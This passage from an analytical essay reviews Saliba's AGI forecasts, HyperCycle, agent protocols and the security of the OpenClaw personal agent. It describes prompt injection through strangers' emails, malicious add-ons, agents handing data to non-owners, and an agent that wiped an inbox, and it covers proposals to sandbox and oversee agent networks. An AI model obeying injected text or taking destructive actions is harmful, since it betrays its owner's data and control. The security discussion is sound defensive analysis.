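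The payments are also getting larger. crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* cites an analysis by the data company Chainalysis, which found that payments above $1 grew from about 49% of the value moved through x402 to about 95% by early 2026. Small payments may still be the most numerous, but most of the money moves in payments large enough to cover an ordinary fee. In PaymentsJournal's *Agentic commerce traffic on Coinbase's protocol has yet to accelerate*, the analyst Joel Hugentobler blamed the slow adoption on the time financial institutions will take to adopt agents. If he is right, a cheaper payment protocol would not have helped much.

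### A machine that needs only time and money

Saliba told Rutt that a machine is an AGI if, when asked what it would need to make itself ten times faster, it answers that it needs ten days and a billion dollars, but no people. He didn't think it had to resemble human intelligence, just as an aeroplane doesn't fly like a bird. After the ten days, somebody can ask the improved machine the same question. Rutt pointed out that people disagree about whether progress would then become very fast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks it would, and the economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. Saliba sided with Kurzweil.

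This is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but a billion dollars can buy a lot of human help. The machine would need chips, buildings and electricity, which people still largely provide. Saliba did not say whether a machine that spends the money on a thousand engineers would meet his definition.

Saliba said he would bet his life that AGI would arrive before 2029, the year Kurzweil has long predicted, and that it was "already almost there". Rutt asked what he was seeing that made him think so. Most of the money and people were in large language models, which Rutt considered a very useful part of the road to AGI but not close to it by themselves. Saliba agreed that they would not be enough, but thought they might provide a way to talk to an AGI. He then repeated his definition of AGI and said it was approaching fast, but named no experiment or system that supported the date.

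Two years later the date looks more reasonable than it did. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. But Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, and it might still fail Saliba's test.

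Evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The lab had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. Even substantial help falls short of AI that can improve itself without engineers. Saliba's forecast has about two years left, so it can't yet be judged wrong.

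### Who gets there first

Rutt was more sceptical about Saliba's claim that a decentralized AGI would come first. He said Goertzel himself had admitted there was no guarantee of beating Google, the Chinese army or the American National Security Agency. Saliba replied that he knew how fast the network could progress because he was working on it. He added that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was afraid of systems of many cooperating agents and did not know that they already existed. Rutt could not check any of this, and had already found little documentation for HyperCycle or TODA and no ready-made tools for using TODA from a programming language.

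Saliba is confident because he thinks agents become more capable when they can call on one another. One translates, another reads scanned text, a third recognizes voices, and together they can do what none could do alone. This is plausible, but it applies at least as well inside a large company. Saliba himself said that the agents inside Microsoft already trust each other. HyperCycle would therefore remove a barrier that its largest competitors don't face. Microsoft's agents don't need TODA/IP to cooperate, and Microsoft can improve all of them at once.

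So far the companies are well ahead. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. No network of small owners has produced a comparable system. Saliba's alliance has also loosened. Two months after he told Rutt that HyperCycle and SingularityNET complemented each other, HyperCycle divided its operations between the TODA team and the SingularityNET team, as Pandey (2024) reported in *HyperCycle Announces Strategic Split into Two Distinct Operations*. The TODA team kept the plan to connect with Microsoft, Meta and Google, while the SingularityNET team chose to work only on decentralized networks with fully open-source software. The company described the split as friendly.

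The idea that AGI could arise from many cooperating agents has since gained support at Google DeepMind, one of the companies Saliba hopes to outrun. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this a patchwork AGI and think safety researchers have neglected it. As in HyperCycle, the agents in their proposal would trade with one another and build reputations. But Tomašev and colleagues see the patchwork as a danger to prepare for. They would keep the agents' economy inside a sandbox, with limited connections to the outside world, and have people audit and oversee it, which nobody would have the authority to do in a network without an off switch.

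## Interviews of 2025 and 2026: connecting, securing and owning AI agents

By April 2025 large companies had begun publishing standards for connecting AI agents, and Saliba was pleased. In his second written interview with Pandey, which HackerNoon published that month, he named Google's A2A, "RCP from fabulous Anthropic" and MIT's NANDA as parts of a global trend, which he seemed to trace back to HyperCycle's work. "RCP" is apparently a mistake for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

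### What the three protocols do

MCP connects an AI model to tools and data, such as a company's database. A2A (Agent2Agent) lets agents from different companies pass work to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send it tasks. In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach repeats Google's comparison with a repair shop, where the mechanic uses the diagnostic equipment through MCP and the customer talks to the manager through A2A.

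NANDA would be the directory where the customer finds the shop. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of very short records, each pointing to a longer document about an agent's abilities. An issuer that others already trust signs the claims in that document. Once two agents have found each other, they can communicate without the index.

Saliba told Pandey that A2A expanded HyperCycle's reach by over 40%, but did not explain what he was measuring. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), and the interview appeared only 20 days later.

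### Do open protocols help HyperCycle?

They support Saliba's forecast. He had said for more than a year that agents from different makers would need a common way to work together, and the largest technology companies now agree. More than 150 organizations supported A2A by its first anniversary, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud services. But support does not mean heavy use, and Glukhov concludes in *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* that A2A is alive but not universal.

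They also weaken the case for his network. Robert Moir of HyperCycle told DefiLlama in 2025 that competitors were building closed systems, "essentially intranets", while HyperCycle was building the equivalent of the internet. It is hard to call A2A closed. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A two months later. A developer can now connect an agent to a stranger's agent without a HyperCycle node or token.

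HyperCycle could still be useful for what the open protocols don't cover. A signed A2A card helps to prove whose agent it is, but not that the agent does good work. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposal for agent identity records, notes that NANDA does not fully define a record of an agent's owner, wallet, reputation and completed tasks. HyperCycle says it can provide some of this. But *TessIndex* is itself an attempt to fill the gap, and more than 60 organizations already back AP2, the payment protocol that works with A2A. Saliba told Pandey that HyperCycle was the missing piece of the puzzle, or even the glue, but it seems more realistic to describe it as an optional service for agents that already use A2A.

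Saliba could object that the same few companies control the standards. The Stack reports that eight of them, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paid $350,000 for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation took over MCP in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. The objection is fair, but influence over the text of a standard does not let Google switch off somebody else's agent. HyperCycle wrote the permanent rules for its own nodes by itself.

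### Strangers and the global brain

Saliba expected agents to deal with agents they don't know over 99% of the time. He reasoned that millions of nodes would grow to billions and then trillions, which could not all belong to one trusted network. He told Pandey that their collaboration "will lead to emergence and non-stop evolutionary cycles". He called the result a global brain, his phrase for AGI. Humans progressed because they could communicate and collaborate, and he thought AI would need to do the same.

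Members of a large network may still deal mostly with a few familiar partners. Early uses of A2A seem to follow this pattern. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant uses it to work with business partners' apps, such as WeChat, and the exchange needs a double authorization.

Agents also handle strangers badly. Galileo Research (2026) summarizes a February 2026 study in which three agents followed requests for data from people who were not their owners, and two others talked to each other in a loop for about an hour. A better network can help an agent identify who is asking, but the agent still has to judge what that person is entitled to.

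Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where humans can watch but not join in, was a rough first experiment with a global brain. It opened on 28 January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million agents, according to IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*. The agents posted, argued, joked and voted on one another's posts, but nothing in IBM's account suggests that they became more intelligent together. Saliba could reasonably reply that they had no common task and no way to earn money, both of which he wants to provide. Even so, Moltbook is a reason to doubt that connecting many agents is enough to create a global brain.

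### OpenClaw and full access

The agent that built Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent. The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw under another name in November 2025, according to *Agents Unleashed*, and it suddenly became popular in late January 2026. It was a main subject of Saliba's most recent known interview, with Vit Lyoshin on An Hour of Innovation that February.

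OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. It can answer email, update a calendar and run commands. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes it as a collection of instructions for a language model, a connector to the user's accounts, and a timer that lets it act on its own schedule. The language model does the reasoning and often belongs to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

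Full access makes such an agent useful because it has to open email to answer it. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said that OpenClaw can be "incredibly powerful if it has full system access". The danger comes from combining three abilities that the reference guide *OpenClaw* describes: seeing private data, reading material from strangers, and taking action. A language model receives both a stranger's email and its owner's instructions as text, so it may follow instructions in the email instead of the owner's.

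In the episode notes, Saliba warns that a single weakness in an agent could expose emails, files and passwords, and even let somebody install malware. Independent findings support this. According to the same guide, the security company SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet in February 2026, and 63% of them ran without authentication. Researchers also found hundreds of malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public collection, with counts from 341 to 1,184 depending on the audit date. The consultancy Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on its own systems.

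### Containers instead of weaker agents

According to the notes, Saliba thinks most current security products reduce risk by limiting what an agent can do, which may take away the reason to have one. He prefers containers, which are closed-off parts of a computer where a program can reach only the files and connections its owner has provided.

This is sound advice, and others have followed it without severely limiting the agent. The United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* describes how a computing centre there built a platform that runs OpenClaw in hardened containers and gives each user a full workspace. Docker, which sells container software, goes further and puts agents inside small disposable virtual machines, so an agent is still confined if it breaks out of its container.

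But a container protects only the computer, and much of what people care about is elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks mentions an agent that wiped an email inbox and then apologized. If the mail was on a provider's server and the agent had permission to manage it, the agent could have wiped the inbox even from inside a working container. The owner could have prevented this by letting the agent read mail but not delete it, or by requiring confirmation before any deletion. Both measures limit what the agent can do, which is the approach Saliba distrusts.

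The 2026 guidance combines the two. Cisco's *OpenClaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026) recommends sandboxes along with accounts without administrator rights, checks on add-ons before installation, and monitoring while the agent runs. AI Engineer's *AI security* adds that dependable limits must be built into software that the model cannot bypass or change, because instructing the model to behave well is not enough. Saliba is right that people should not strip an agent of every useful ability, but he makes the choice sound starker than it is.

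### Keeping one's own data

According to the notes, Saliba believes that platforms and governments will capture people's data if people don't capture and secure it themselves. He sees no problem with saving more personal data, as long as the owner encrypts and controls it.

A case from August 2026 shows why someone might want their own copy. In *Context is data and nobody is asking*, artificialcode recounts that the AI agent service Manus could not get its users' data back from Meta, so it asked them to back it up by the 23rd and upload it again two days later. Anyone who missed the message risked losing all their data. Spadea, Carta, Dasgupta and a colleague (2026) describe a more orderly arrangement, in which agents run locally, directly on a data store that the user holds.

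Encryption offers limited protection because the agent has to read the data to use it. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, so encrypting the disk would protect them from someone who steals the laptop, but not from someone who tricks the agent into handing them over. If the agent relies on a company's model, it also sends that company whatever data the model needs. Saving more data therefore adds risk, even with good security.

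### What the owner of an agent owns

The notes end by describing work in which people manage fleets of agents that run day and night. Supervising them is difficult because an owner who has to approve every step will be up all night, while agents that act without approval may empty an inbox before the owner wakes up. Someone with twenty agents needs either very reliable ones or tight limits on what they can do.

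Saliba makes a stronger economic claim, that the internet of AI will create enormous wealth and only people who own their agents will share in it. Taken literally, this is wrong, since someone who rents an agent by the month or owns shares in Google can profit too. It is also unclear why owning an agent would make money. Anyone can download OpenClaw for free, so having a copy gives nobody an advantage. The money is more likely to go to people with something scarce, such as a good model, valuable data or loyal customers. In 2025 Saliba told Pandey that owners of node factories would receive an "enclosure" able to produce 1,024 licences for each participating program. Those licences will be worth something only if customers can't get an equally good program for free.

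Owning the agent also does not mean owning the model it runs on. The company behind the model can cut the owner off, as Microsoft could in the text-recognition example, or change how the model behaves. metacircuits argues in *The internet of agents will make or break democracy*, much as Saliba does, that people should adopt local, personal agents before platforms take control of their work, but recommends starting with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Henry addresses the problem more directly in *Personal AI manifesto*, calling for tools that do not depend on any single provider, with a model on the user's own machine as a fallback. OpenClaw allows this, though a model small enough for a home computer will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones.

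Owners also need the skill to secure their agents. A speaker on This Week in Startups called OpenClaw "a tinkerer's dream", but the thousands of unprotected installations suggest that many tinkerers set it up incorrectly. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same machine, so many of these owners had probably changed the setting themselves. People at home usually have no security team to catch such mistakes, as a large company does.

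Someone who can't secure an agent will need help, which brings back the third party that Saliba wanted to remove. UNU's platform provides such help through central login and records of what happens, but it also gives the organization that runs it a good deal of control. Saliba may have his own answer. The episode's timestamps include two segments on Mosaic Spot, labelled "AI Security for Everyone" and "Secure AI Interaction Layer". Mosaic Spot is not among the show's listed sponsors, so it is probably a product he was presenting.

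### From AGI to the user's computer

In 2024 Saliba mostly asked who would control AGI. By 2026 he was asking whether ordinary users could control the agents on their own computers. This question is more practical, and his advice on it is easier to check and mostly better supported.

Much of Saliba's earlier message remained. He had told Pandey in February 2024 that HyperCycle was building "the global AI brain", and the 2026 episode has a segment on the global brain. The warning about missing out also appears in his 2024 CoinDesk biography, which mentions letting everyone take part in managing AI resources "so they aren't left out". In both years his remedy was to own a piece of the system, and he led a company that sold such pieces.

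Saliba's statements about the role of humans are harder to reconcile. On The Mindplex Podcast, he expected AI to replace people as the users who set the rules. According to the 2026 notes, human agency must stay at the centre as agents become more powerful. If he has changed his mind, his new position is better, but it needs a mechanism to stop owners from handing all their decisions to their agents.

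Personal security also does not address Saliba's original worry. If everyone kept their agents in good containers and encrypted their data, theft would be harder, but a company could still build AGI on its own servers. People with their own agents might depend less on that company, which is presumably what he hopes. They would still depend on it if their agents ran on its model.
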